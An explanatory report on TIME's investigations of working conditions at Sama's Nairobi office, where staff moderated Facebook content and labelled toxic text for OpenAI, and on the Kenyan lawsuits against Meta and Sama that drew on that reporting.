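# TIME's investigations of Sama and the Kenyan cases brought by Nzili and Sumbi Advocates

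## What did TIME's February 2022 report reveal about Facebook moderation at Sama?

Sama was an outsourcing company headquartered in California, with a large office in Nairobi, Kenya. It mainly labelled data, tagging examples for AI systems to learn from, and its clients included Google, Microsoft and Walmart. It began as a non-profit called Samasource, then became a business and shortened its name in early 2021. Sama described itself as an "ethical AI" company, and its executives liked to say that the best way to help poor countries was to "give work, not aid". In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

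From 2019 Sama also moderated content for Facebook, with its staff reviewing posts and deciding whether they stayed up. Nearly 200 moderators, who between them spoke at least 11 African languages, worked in the Nairobi office and covered the whole of sub-Saharan Africa, including Ethiopia during its civil war. Sama did not name Facebook as a client on its website. The arrangement became widely known on 14 February 2022, when Billy Perrigo, a correspondent in TIME magazine's London bureau, published an investigation of it. Outsourced moderation had been reported on before. Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, noted that ten years earlier a Moroccan moderator had told the website Gawker that he earned a dollar an hour screening Facebook posts. Perrigo's investigation focused on the African hub and drew on its internal documents.

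The lawyers Perrigo named in the article were Foxglove, a legal NGO in London, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan public-interest law firm. The article does not mention Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, the Kenyan law firm that later took the moderators' complaints to court. Mercy Mutemi was the firm's managing partner during that litigation. According to the Ford Foundation's profile *Mercy Mutemi*, the firm works for fair regulation and deployment of technology across Africa. Mutemi's earlier cases concerned free expression, privacy, biometric systems and internet access, according to Foxglove's *Mercy Mutemi, Nzili and Sumbi Associates*.

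Claims about Sama vary in how well they are established. When Perrigo writes that he saw a payslip for a certain sum, that is a reported fact, because a journalist checked it and a magazine vouches for it, although readers cannot inspect the payslip. When a former employee tells him that managers made threats, the article is evidence only that the employee said so. The threats remain an allegation even if the employee repeats them in a court filing, including an affidavit (a written statement sworn to be true). A court finding requires a judge to weigh the evidence and rule on the point. The article contains no court findings on these claims, because Foxglove was still preparing its case in February 2022.

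### The evidence

*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and on hundreds of pages of documents, including company emails, payslips and contracts. Most of the employees spoke anonymously because they feared legal consequences if they disclosed what they did or for whom. Two former employees, Daniel Motaung and Jason White, both South African, gave their names. Sama dismissed Motaung in 2019 and White in 2020.

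The documents cover pay, contractual hours, the use of performance targets, Facebook's instructions on videos, the workers' 2019 demands and the stated grounds for Motaung's dismissal. The article relies on testimony for how Sama recruited people, how managers handled requests for breaks and what executives said to workers in private.

Some of Perrigo's sources received legal and psychological help from The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, as the article disclosed. In *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Perrigo said that the network had put Motaung in touch with a therapist, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The network was not neutral. In *TIME's revelations on Facebook content moderation made possible by whistleblower support* (2022), released on the day of publication, it took credit for making the revelations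 possible and named Foxglove among the groups it campaigned with. A sceptic could fairly want corroboration for accounts from people whose supporters were preparing to sue, but this concern applies much less to a payslip or a letter on company paper.

### Pay and hours

Perrigo saw payslips showing that foreign moderators earned around 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, including a relocation bonus. After tax, they took home about $440, or roughly $2.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. Kenyan moderators received no relocation bonus, and Perrigo put their take-home pay at about $1.46 an hour, which most later coverage repeated as "$1.50 per hour".

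Sama told TIME that moderators earned triple the Kenyan minimum wage, but did not offer a different salary figure. It also said that a pay audit, which it ran after employees asked for more money, had found that they already earned double the living wage for the region. Perrigo cited a 2021 study by three MIT researchers, who found that average pay at Sama, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the minimum wage. None of this contradicts the payslips. Sama was comparing its moderators with other workers in Kenya, while the moderators compared themselves with people doing the same job for Facebook elsewhere. In the United States, outsourced moderators typically started at $18 an hour. Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, had defended setting pay by local standards in a 2018 BBC interview, arguing that much higher wages would distort the local labour market. Workers told Perrigo that their wages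 covered basic living costs and left nothing to save.

Accounts of the moderators' working hours differed. Sama's statement said it capped their work at 37 hours a week, and its blog post two days after publication put the figure at 37.4. Perrigo had seen a 2019 contract under which employees could work up to 45 hours a week without extra pay. In a follow-up article in March 2022, TIME reported that, according to moderators, the 37.4 hours covered only the time they spent logged into Facebook's systems looking at content. Meetings and wellness time brought the week to 40 hours, they said, and the daily hour-long break brought it to 45. TIME had also seen emails from 2019 in which managers told staff to be on duty for the full 45 hours, not including breaks, because of demand from the client.

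If the same take-home pay is spread over 37.4 hours, a Kenyan moderator earned about $1.76 an hour and a foreign one about $2.65, a fifth more than Perrigo's figures. Both rates are still low compared with what other Facebook moderators earned.

### Fifty seconds an item

Sama tracked the average number of seconds each moderator took per item, called average handling time. Idris, a serving moderator who spoke under a pseudonym, told Perrigo that the target was 50 seconds, however long or disturbing the material. Employees said the target could fall to 36 seconds or rise to 70 depending on workload and staffing. Moderators who were too slow risked a reprimand, then removal from the Facebook contract to an internal training programme and, Idris believed, dismissal. Perrigo also confirmed from several performance reviews that managers scored moderators on handling time and quality.

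When working hours are fixed, a target for the average time per item implies a daily target. Employees said they were expected to spend around eight hours a day logged in, which comes to 576 items at 50 seconds each. The figure rises to 800 at 36 seconds an item and drops to about 411 at 70. Sama's own cap of 37.4 hours a week, spread over five days, gives nearly 540 items a day at 50 seconds each.

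Facebook had publicly denied working this way. In a 2018 blog post, Ellen Silver, its vice president of operations, wrote that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts" and that the company encouraged them to take the time they needed. The first claim may have been literally true, since nobody told Perrigo of a written rule demanding 576 decisions. The second is hard to reconcile with managers scoring moderators on their speed every week. Ben Walters, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company Meta, said that Meta asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Sama did not answer questions about its targets. Idris blamed Sama's managers for the pressure, but thought they applied it because they were anxious about Facebook. He recalled them explaining that the client had noticed a high handling time.

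Moderators were assessed on accuracy as well as speed, and had to make the correct decision at least 84% of the time. A more senior colleague, the quality analyst, reviewed some items a second time. If the two disagreed, the analyst's decision stood and the moderator's score fell. The score also fell if both wanted a post removed but gave different reasons. Facebook's protective features let moderators blur videos or turn them black and white, but one employee avoided using them because a mistake on an image he could not see properly would count against him.

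Perrigo also saw previously unreported Facebook guidelines. Moderators were to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video and then approve it if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's AI systems had flagged specific points in it. Walters said the aim was to let moderators use their judgement and not waste time on long videos that did not appear to break the rules.

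Perrigo wrote that this rule "might explain" why videos inciting violence in Ethiopia had stayed online. The example was a two-hour video in which a man speaking Amharic called people married to Tigrayans or Oromos traitors, and said in effect that Ethiopia should contain no members of either group. An Ethiopian group, Network Against Hate Speech, said in March 2021 that it had reported the video to Facebook, which then took at least three more months to remove it. The example only partly fits Perrigo's explanation, because the 15-second shortcut did not apply where users had flagged specific points in a video, and a long delay after a complaint could have other causes, such as too few Amharic speakers or a backlog. The guidelines are therefore rather weak evidence of why this video stayed online, though they are good evidence of how Facebook told people to work.

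### Recruitment and breaks

Motaung, a 27-year-old graduate looking for his first job, answered an online advertisement for Zulu speakers in early 2019. He told Perrigo that he expected to remove false information from social media, and that nobody at the interview warned him about disturbing material. He said Sama explained what he would be watching only after he had moved to Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Several other moderators gave similar accounts. Two of them, from different countries, said they had answered agency advertisements for "call center agents". Perrigo does not report seeing those advertisements.

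Sama told TIME that it had since changed its onboarding to "be more transparent about what to expect". This is in tension with the blog post, later revised, in which Sama (2022) called it "completely inaccurate" to suggest that it had hired anyone under false pretences, and said that recruiters showed candidates sample content from the first interview. Both replies could be true if recruiters began showing samples after 2019, but the post gives no start date.

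Moderators were supposed to have at least an hour of "wellness breaks" a week, but some said they had to beg for them. A former counsellor at Sama told Perrigo that managers had the final say over breaks and repeatedly refused them on grounds of productivity. This is the most useful account because it comes from someone other than the moderators requesting breaks, though it is still the word of one person who asked not to be named. Sama said that it had revisited its mental health processes after employees raised concerns in 2019. Its revised post also described one and a half hours of mandatory breaks a day and counselling on demand around the clock. The daily figure combines meals and wellness time, so it can't be compared with the hour a week that moderators said they struggled to get.

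Perrigo knew of at least two moderators who had resigned after diagnoses that included PTSD, anxiety and depression. Many others described trauma but said they could not afford the care they needed to get a diagnosis.

### The Alliance and Motaung's dismissal

In July 2019 Motaung and some colleagues began comparing grievances, and their WhatsApp group soon had more than 100 members. They discussed trauma, misleading recruitment and new compulsory night shifts. Kenyan members objected to earning about 30% less than foreigners and said they were still waiting for promised medical insurance. Motaung turned the discussion into a list of demands, which included doubling everyone's pay. The document, which Perrigo saw, gave management seven days to "substantively engage" before the employees would strike.

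The group, now calling itself the Alliance, presented the demands on 30 July. Two senior executives joined by video from San Francisco. Motaung and others present said the executives dismissed the demands, saying that plenty of people wanted these jobs. Within days both executives were in Nairobi. Sama suspended Motaung, told him to stay away from the office and barred him from speaking to colleagues. It said some of them had accused him of bullying and coercing them into signing. Motaung said it was ridiculous to suggest he had bullied more than 100 people into asking for better pay, and he suspected that the company had pressed his accusers into making statements.

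Meanwhile one of the executives, Cindy Abramson, met participants individually. Two of the more vocal employees said Abramson flattered them and hinted at promotion if they could persuade the others to back down. Three rank-and-file participants said she told them to leave the Alliance or lose their jobs. Many people withdrew their signatures, and the effort ended before the seven days were up. Abramson, who had left Sama by 2022, declined to comment. Sama did not respond to the allegations of intimidation, but said it had flown its leaders in to meet everyone in person and address their concerns.

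Sama dismissed Motaung in a letter dated 20 August 2019, accusing him of "acts that could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion". The company classed these as gross misconduct and said they had disrupted business and put its relationship with its client, Facebook, "at great risk". It also noted his leading role in the Alliance and his advice to colleagues not to attend the individual meetings, so Motaung's account is not the only evidence linking his dismissal to the organising. This does not settle whether the dismissal was unlawful. Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal over "past, present or anticipated trade union membership", but an employer may punish real coercion, and Perrigo did not report seeing any statement from the colleagues who supposedly complained. Motaung said he was drafting papers to register the Alliance as a union when the letter came. "I think they found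 out," he told Perrigo, but this was a guess about Sama's motive that the letter does not confirm. After his work permit was cancelled, he had three weeks to leave Kenya, and the union was never formed.

Sama's main rebuttal was that "there never was a strike or labor action". There was no strike, but Perrigo had described an attempted one that was called off before the deadline. Denying any "labor action" is a stretch, given a written list of demands that included a strike deadline. Foxglove's *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators* observed that Sama's blog post denied almost nothing of what Motaung had said about the organising and his removal. Sama said only of the dismissal that it had let go three employees who had "violated workplace rules".

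White's account bears on what Facebook may have known about pay and conditions at Sama. He had taken part in the Alliance and kept asking about tax deductions and a promised work permit for his girlfriend, who also worked at Sama. In July 2020 he and a colleague complained to the South African embassy in Nairobi, in emails that Perrigo reviewed. White said a manager then offered him two months' salary to stop talking about pay and conditions, which he refused. He said Sama later charged him with unauthorised contact with a Facebook employee. He believed the charge referred to an email in which he had told a visiting Facebook staff member what he earned and asked whether she thought Sama was exploiting people. Meta said the recipient had followed protocol. Its general statement added that it encourages reviewers to raise issues and regularly audits its partners. Five moderators told Perrigo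 that before visits by Facebook staff, Sama's managers instructed them not to discuss their pay.

### Correction and pay rise

On 15 February TIME corrected two details about the pandemic. The article had said that many employees returned to the office without having been able to get a COVID-19 vaccine, but Sama had offered vaccines, though some staff were unvaccinated. The article had also said that an email told employees to pay between $22 and $57 towards home-office equipment. Those prices came from an online form and applied only to people who wanted something other than the basic $30 furniture that Sama provided. The correction did not concern pay, targets or the events of 2019. TIME also added Meta's objection to the charge that it exported trauma to poorer countries. Meta said it had more than 20 moderation sites, including some in Germany, Spain, Ireland and the United States, and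 needed reviewers who knew local languages and culture.

A Meta employee posted the article on the company's staff forum the day it came out. In a comment that TIME later quoted, another employee worried about the reference to audits, saying that Meta had either not audited Sama, audited it and accepted the findings, or used auditors who missed the problem. TIME asked Meta to share the audits, but Meta did not acknowledge the request.

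At a meeting on 1 March 2022, Sama told its moderators that each would receive an extra 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, an increase of between 30% and 50%, plus a yearly bonus of one month's salary. Because the raise was a flat sum, the lowest-paid Kenyans got the largest percentage increase, and their take-home pay rose from about $1.50 to about $2.20 an hour. Habel Kamau, a human resources director, told the moderators that the raise was not a result of the article and would have come anyway. He said that the money came from budget cuts elsewhere in Sama and that Meta was not paying more. There is reason to doubt his denial, since Sama had refused a raise in 2019 and announced this one two weeks after a TIME cover story, but nobody has produced a document showing what prompted the decision. Motaung welcomed the increase but said it was too small, since the Alliance had asked for double.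 In May he sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi.

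## How did the lawsuits against Meta draw on the 2022 report?

Foxglove began preparing its case before the article appeared. It had worked with Facebook moderators in several countries since 2019, and Perrigo reported that it had already warned Sama of legal action over Motaung's dismissal, with help from the Katiba Institute. Ten days after publication, Foxglove wrote that the two groups were "gearing up for legal action". Motaung's lawyers sent Meta and Sama a letter of demand in late March 2022, according to *Facebook Faces Legal Action in Kenya over Poor Working Conditions* (Wanjohi, 2022). Both companies replied. On 10 May, Nzili and Sumbi filed a constitutional petition, a Kenyan court action alleging a violation of constitutional rights, at the Employment and Labour Relations Court in Nairobi.

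Foxglove wrote in *Daniel Motaung launches world-first case*, published to mark the filing, that the case "would not be possible" without Perrigo's reporting. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the same post's description of the filing as a milestone that had taken three years' work. The publicity may well have helped Foxglove raise donations, which the post asked for, or find more moderators, but Foxglove did not explain how the reporting had made the case possible.

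### The Motaung petition

Motaung sued Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, Meta Platforms, Inc. and Meta Platforms Ireland on behalf of all current and former moderators at the Nairobi hub and sought compensation for more than 240 people. He alleged breaches of 15 articles of the constitution and asked for 16 forms of relief, according to the Court of Appeal of Kenya's summary of the petition in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023).

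It is unclear whether the petition or Motaung's supporting affidavit cites the TIME article. The law firm set out the case for journalists in a press release, Nzili & Sumbi Advocates' *Whistle-blower sues Facebook and agent, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, for Human Trafficking* (2022). Neither the petition passages quoted in the release nor the Court of Appeal's summary mentions TIME. The release's annexes included the petition, Motaung's affidavit, affidavits from two expert witnesses, the letter of demand, the companies' replies and screenshots of job advertisements. The same list links to the TIME article, next to a Guardian story about unions at Amazon, but this was background reading for reporters and does not show that the lawyers used the article as evidence in court. The allegations in the release rest mainly on Motaung's account of what happened to him and on the advertisements.

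Those advertisements are stronger evidence of deceptive recruitment than the article had offered. Perrigo had relied on moderators' memories of them, whereas the petition identified specific ones, including "Zulu Speaking Call Centre Agents (Based in Kenya)". Motaung alleged that Sama revealed the details of the job only after people had signed a contract with a strict non-disclosure agreement, and that it did not let them keep a copy of either document. He also said Sama first told him he would be shortlisted as a "Quality Analyst", then on 26 February 2019 offered him the post of "Content Moderator at Samasource Kenya". The offer therefore named the job, but he disputes whether anyone explained what a content moderator would have to watch, or for which company.

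The lawsuit also went further on trauma. In February, Motaung had avoided telling Perrigo what he saw at work because he believed the non-disclosure agreement still bound him. Three months later, his lawyers said the court would hear that the first video he remembered moderating was a live stream of a beheading.

The petition turned complaints about pay into legal claims for unpaid overtime, unequal pay for equal work, double taxation, unlawful deductions and relocation allowances that Sama had not paid in full. The article had reported concerns similar to some of these claims, such as Jason White's questions about tax, but Perrigo did not establish whether Sama was deducting too much. The lawyers may not have known the full answer either, since they asked the court to order Sama to account for the deductions and give every worker a complete set of payslips.

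Both documents describe the Alliance and Motaung's dismissal. Perrigo's evidence was about Sama's managers, but Motaung also accused Meta, alleging that both companies had threatened and intimidated him and his colleagues for forming a union. The dismissal letter gives his claim against Meta limited support, because it shows that Sama was worried about its client but not that the client asked for anyone to be dismissed.

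The allegations of human trafficking and forced labour were not in the article, which came closest when it quoted a serving moderator who said the job felt "like modern slavery". Under international law, recruiting people by deception in order to exploit them is trafficking, even without kidnapping, so the job advertisements matter a great deal to the case. Even if a court accepted everything in the article, it would still have to decide whether low pay, misleading recruitment and dependence on an employer for a work permit amount to trafficking or forced labour.

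Motaung also claimed that Meta was the moderators' real employer. Perrigo had reported that moderators worked in Facebook's software and under its guidelines, and that Facebook staff flew in from Dublin every few months to train them. These facts support the claim, but Perrigo did not say they made Meta the moderators' legal employer, and Meta maintains that it never employed Motaung.

The main orders that Motaung sought would:

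- make moderators hired through Sama direct employees of the two Meta companies
- require an independent audit of human rights and psychological health at the hub, with recommendations to the court within 30 days
- bar the companies from interfering with moderators' freedom to speak or unionise, and make them post notices of these rights in the office and on Facebook's intranet
- compensate every current and former moderator and pay for lifetime treatment of mental illness caused by the work
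- make Sama repay unlawful deductions.

Foxglove added that Facebook would have to give outsourced moderators mental health support and a pay scale equivalent to its own employees'. This is far more than the doubling of pay the Alliance had demanded in 2019.

In its grounds of opposition, filed on 16 May, Sama said that Motaung's dismissal was lawful, but most of its other objections concerned whether he could sue. One was that he was a foreigner who did not live in Kenya, though his dismissal had forced him to leave the country.

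The case also needed witnesses. Perrigo could quote moderators without naming them, but in court they would have to testify, and those still at Sama risked losing their jobs. Muthoni (2022), in *Moderators seek court protection to testify against social media firm*, reported that in June 2022 serving moderators asked the court to lift their non-disclosure agreements so they could testify. Four wanted to do so anonymously, according to TIME. A year later, Motaung's lawyers told the Court of Appeal of Kenya that no judge had yet heard his application to preserve his witnesses and the evidence that Meta held. By then Sama was laying off its moderators, and he feared losing all his witnesses.

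### The dispute over publicity

On 14 June 2022, Motaung spoke in London alongside Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked thousands of pages of company documents. TIME (2022) reported that at a hearing on 27 June, Sama's lawyer, Terry Mwango, told the judge that Motaung's public statements risked prejudicing the case. Mwango asked for a formal order to stop Motaung and his lawyers from discussing the case in public. Meta's lawyer, Fred Ojiambo, supported the request and urged the judge to "crack the whip".

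The companies accused Motaung of breaking the sub judice rule, which limits public comment on matters before a court. Mutemi answered that he and his representatives had avoided discussing the specifics of the case in public, and that the companies had produced no evidence that a gagging order was necessary. She also argued that such an order would violate his freedom of expression. The judge declined to impose one immediately, but invited the companies to bring contempt proceedings if they found evidence to support them.

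Sama's chief marketing officer, Suzin Wold, told TIME that the judge had "cautioned all the parties" against commenting on the case in any forum. This is compatible with TIME's account, since a judge can refuse a formal order and still tell both sides to be careful. The request had some effect, since Foxglove's *People Power forces Facebook and Sama to think again on gagging order* gave it as the reason for the group's recent silence about the case.

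On 21 July more than 80 organisations and individuals published People vs. Big Tech's *Stop Facebook from Silencing Whistleblower Daniel Motaung*, an open letter to the chief executives of Meta and Sama. The signatories included Haugen, Kenya's Central Organization of Trade Unions and The Signals Network, which had supported some of Perrigo's sources. They demanded that the companies stop trying to silence Motaung and support a union for moderators. They also accused Facebook of "a racist calculation", because it had left Haugen, who is white, free to speak while trying to gag Motaung, who is Black. Haugen had said that she faced no similar attempt and that her race and gender had protected her. The comparison is imperfect, since the sub judice argument could be used against Motaung, who was suing the company, but not against Haugen, who had leaked documents.

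The companies then backed down. In emails quoted in Perrigo's *Human Rights Groups Call on Facebook to Drop ‘Racist’ Attempt to Silence* (2022), Wold wrote that Sama had not filed for a gag order and did not plan to. Meta said it had not brought contempt proceedings and would not do so in future. Wold's denial was only narrowly true, because Sama's lawyer had asked for a gag order in court. Foxglove attributed the retreat to TIME's coverage and the letter. The timing fits, but the companies gave no reason, and they may instead have backed down because they lacked the evidence the judge wanted.

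The matter came up again in the dismissed moderators' case, which Nzili and Sumbi filed in 2023. The moderators said managers had warned them not to talk about working conditions. A ruling in that case, the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), summarises a sworn reply from Annpeace Alwala, a vice-president at Sama, who denied that Sama had gagged anyone. She said it had emailed employees to convey a court order against discussing the matter in the press, and had told them to send media inquiries through its office.

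This is a stronger description than Sama gave in 2022, when Wold spoke of a caution to the parties. The judge may have made an order at a later hearing, but this part of the ruling summarizes Alwala's affidavit and is not a finding that such an order existed. An order about press comment on one case also would not obviously justify a general warning not to talk about working conditions. In the same proceedings, Sama also used the sub judice rule to argue that the court should strike out the new claims about toxic work and damage to health, because Motaung's petition already raised them.

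### The Ethiopian hate-speech petition

In December 2022 Nzili and Sumbi Advocates filed a second case against Meta, this time for people harmed by Facebook posts. The firm represented two men, Meareg and Tekle, who sued Meta Platforms, Inc. in Kenya's High Court together with the Katiba Institute (*Petition*, 2022). Sama was not a party to the case.

Abrham Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war between the Ethiopian government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a Facebook page with 50,000 followers published his photograph, identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of abuses. A second post said he had helped the Front and named his neighbourhood. Abrham says he reported the posts repeatedly, starting on 14 October. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home and shot him, and he died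 outside his house. Eight days later, according to the petition, Facebook told Abrham it had removed the first post for breaking its rules, but the post was still online in December 2022. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International in Nairobi, alleges that more than 30 hateful posts targeted him and that he cannot safely go home.

The petition mentions neither TIME nor Sama. The only point it shares with Perrigo's reporting on the moderation of Ethiopian content is the role of the Nairobi office. It omits the 15-second rule for videos, which could not explain why the posts about the professor stayed up, because those were captioned photographs. It also omits the resignation of six Ethiopian moderators in a single week in January 2022. Meareg and Tekle instead alleged that Facebook's ranking system promoted hateful posts because they provoked reactions, and that its moderators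 covered only three of Ethiopia's 85 languages.

The overlap is greater on working conditions. The petitioners alleged that moderators had impossible daily targets, only seconds for each decision, penalties for mistakes, too little psychological support and lower pay than their counterparts abroad. All of this was in Perrigo's article, but the petition uses none of his figures. The petition's glossary defines average handling time and "no handling time", a measure of how long a moderator is logged in without reaching a decision. Perrigo had seen an email criticising a moderator for such time but did not use the term. By the time of the petition, the firm had been representing moderators for seven months, and it probably learned the term from them.

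In the petition, Meareg and Tekle say these conditions made it impossible for moderators to do the job effectively, which left users exposed to incitement. Haugen had told Perrigo in February that conditions at Sama seemed to have seriously affected Facebook's ability to police content in Ethiopia. The link is plausible, but nobody has traced the posts about the professor to an overworked moderator. The petitioners say there is "no doubt" that Abrham's report reached someone in Nairobi. They infer this from where Facebook sent posts in Ethiopian languages for review.

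Meareg and Tekle asked the court to order changes to Facebook's algorithm, an apology, and proof within 30 days that enough moderators were working in "a fair working environment". They also proposed a victims' fund of 250 billion shillings, about $2 billion at the time, and a second fund of 50 billion shillings for users in Kenya who had seen hateful sponsored posts.

The Nairobi hub also gave the petitioners a reason to sue in Kenya. Meta is an American company, the killing took place in Ethiopia and Abrham lives in Minnesota. His strongest link to Kenya was the claim that someone there had decided, or failed to decide, what to do about the posts. Tekle had another link because he lived in Nairobi, where Facebook had shown him the posts about himself. The petitioners also relied on the fact that Meta sold advertising aimed at Kenyan users and paid tax in Kenya.

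Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and that the dispute arose from Facebook's terms of service, which require such claims to be brought in American courts. In April 2025 the High Court refused to strike out the petition. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court held it had jurisdiction because Facebook was operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Sama stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the filing. The court also held that the case raised questions substantial enough for a bench of several judges.

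That ruling settled only where the case could proceed. The High Court had not yet decided whether Meta bore any responsibility for the professor's death. On 12 November 2026, it was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add.

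## What did the January 2023 report reveal, and how did the ChatGPT workers' petition use it?

Sama also labelled text for OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Perrigo told CJR that he learned OpenAI was a client only after publishing his first Sama investigation. He was still reporting the story when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ChatGPT was famous when TIME published the story on 18 January 2023.

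Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees from the project, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. He interviewed far fewer people than for the Facebook story, but OpenAI confirmed the central claim that Sama's staff in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

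### Why OpenAI needed the labels

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, learned to write by training on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Some of that text was abusive, which made the model prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo wrote that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to go through the training data by hand. OpenAI instead built an AI system to detect toxic language, as Facebook and other social media companies had done.

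Such a detector learns from passages that people have tagged as, say, hate speech or sexual abuse, and can then recognise similar passages it has not seen before. OpenAI could use it to catch a chatbot's toxic answers before users see them, and to help remove toxic passages from text collected to train later models.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label. Some described child sexual abuse, bestiality, torture or suicide in graphic detail. *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode, reports that people wrote some of the passages and AI systems generated others. Labelling sometimes required judgement. In March 2022, one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if it began with a rape but later showed the victim responding willingly. The document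 that Perrigo saw records no answer.

OpenAI's statement and Perrigo's account say the workers' labels were for a filter separate from the model. Sama delivered the last of these labels eight months before ChatGPT came out. Press coverage often says, loosely, that the workers "trained ChatGPT". TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* called the work reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a different process in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

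### Pay and workload

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split around three dozen workers (about 50, according to The Wall Street Journal) into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were "agents", the most junior labellers. Three employees said agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, about $70 more because the material was explicit, and a commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that agents took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts could earn up to $2 an hour.

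Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The lowest-paid agents took home about 11 cents of each dollar, and the best-paid analysts about 16 cents. Sama replied that the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, salaries, benefits, and the analysts and team leaders assigned to the project. This is a fair objection to treating the whole difference as profit, but Sama gave no breakdown, so it is impossible to say how much it kept.

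The size of the contracts is another reason to be careful with the comparison. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Three dozen people working 45-hour weeks would use that up in about ten weeks, yet the project was supposed to last a year. Perhaps most of them spent only part of their time on it, or perhaps OpenAI did not pay for every hour they worked, in which case wages took a larger share of its payments than one would calculate from the hourly rates.

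OpenAI told the Journal it had not known that the workers received only a small fraction of the fee. TheWrap reported that OpenAI "believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 per hour". If this means OpenAI expected the workers to receive the whole fee, it is hard to believe, since any outsourcing company has to cover its own costs.

Sama disputed several of the claims in Perrigo's article:

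| | Workers' accounts and documents, as Perrigo reported them | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with licensed therapists available at any time |

The workers' figures gave a labeller between two and four minutes for each passage, and Sama's gave nearly eight. Perrigo reported that passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Nobody could read 250 of the longest in a shift, so the higher numbers are plausible only for shorter texts. According to the Journal, the passages were at first no more than two sentences long and later grew to five or six paragraphs. The two sides may therefore have been describing different months, though neither said so. Richard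 Mathenge, who led one of the teams, later put the target even higher, at 250 to 350 "pages" a day (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

Sama's and Perrigo's accounts of pay are closer than they look. Sama's hourly range starts only 14 cents above Perrigo's, and the company declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. That same month, Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, according to Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. An agent's basic salary and bonus came to about $240, which falls within that range. Even $323 a month is only about $2 an hour for a 37.5-hour week, so Sama's monthly figures fit Perrigo's account better than they fit the company's own hourly range. Mathenge told TheWrap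 that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less, which is lower than any rate reported by Perrigo, who had seen payslips.

Sama also told Quartz that its pay was more than double Kenya's minimum wage. Perrigo pointed out that Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, slightly more than agents took home.

All four employees told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a passage that described bestiality taking place in front of a child. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

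### The image project

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. The project appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also makes image generators, did not say why it wanted the images, only that labelling harmful images was "a necessary step" in making its tools safer. A billing document that Perrigo saw recorded a sample batch of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. The document listed some of them as "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Other categories covered rape, bestiality and graphic death or injury.

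The companies gave different accounts of how this happened. Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, saying it had never wanted C4 images and had told Sama so as soon as the matter came up. The wording of the additional instructions might show which account is right, but Perrigo did not report seeing them.

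OpenAI's account also changed. It first confirmed that it had received images that "included, but were not limited to" C4. It later said that it had not opened the files and so could not confirm whether any were C4. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI was only repeating the labels on the delivery in the first. The billing document is good evidence that someone had classed images as C4, but not of what the images contained.

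Sama also said that its employees dealing with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper checks, and that it had dismissed some of them after a review.

### Why the work ended

Sama said its East Africa team raised concerns about the images with executives "right away", and that the company then stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its other work for OpenAI. Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text in March 2022, eight months early. Both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI said the partnership was worth about $150,000.

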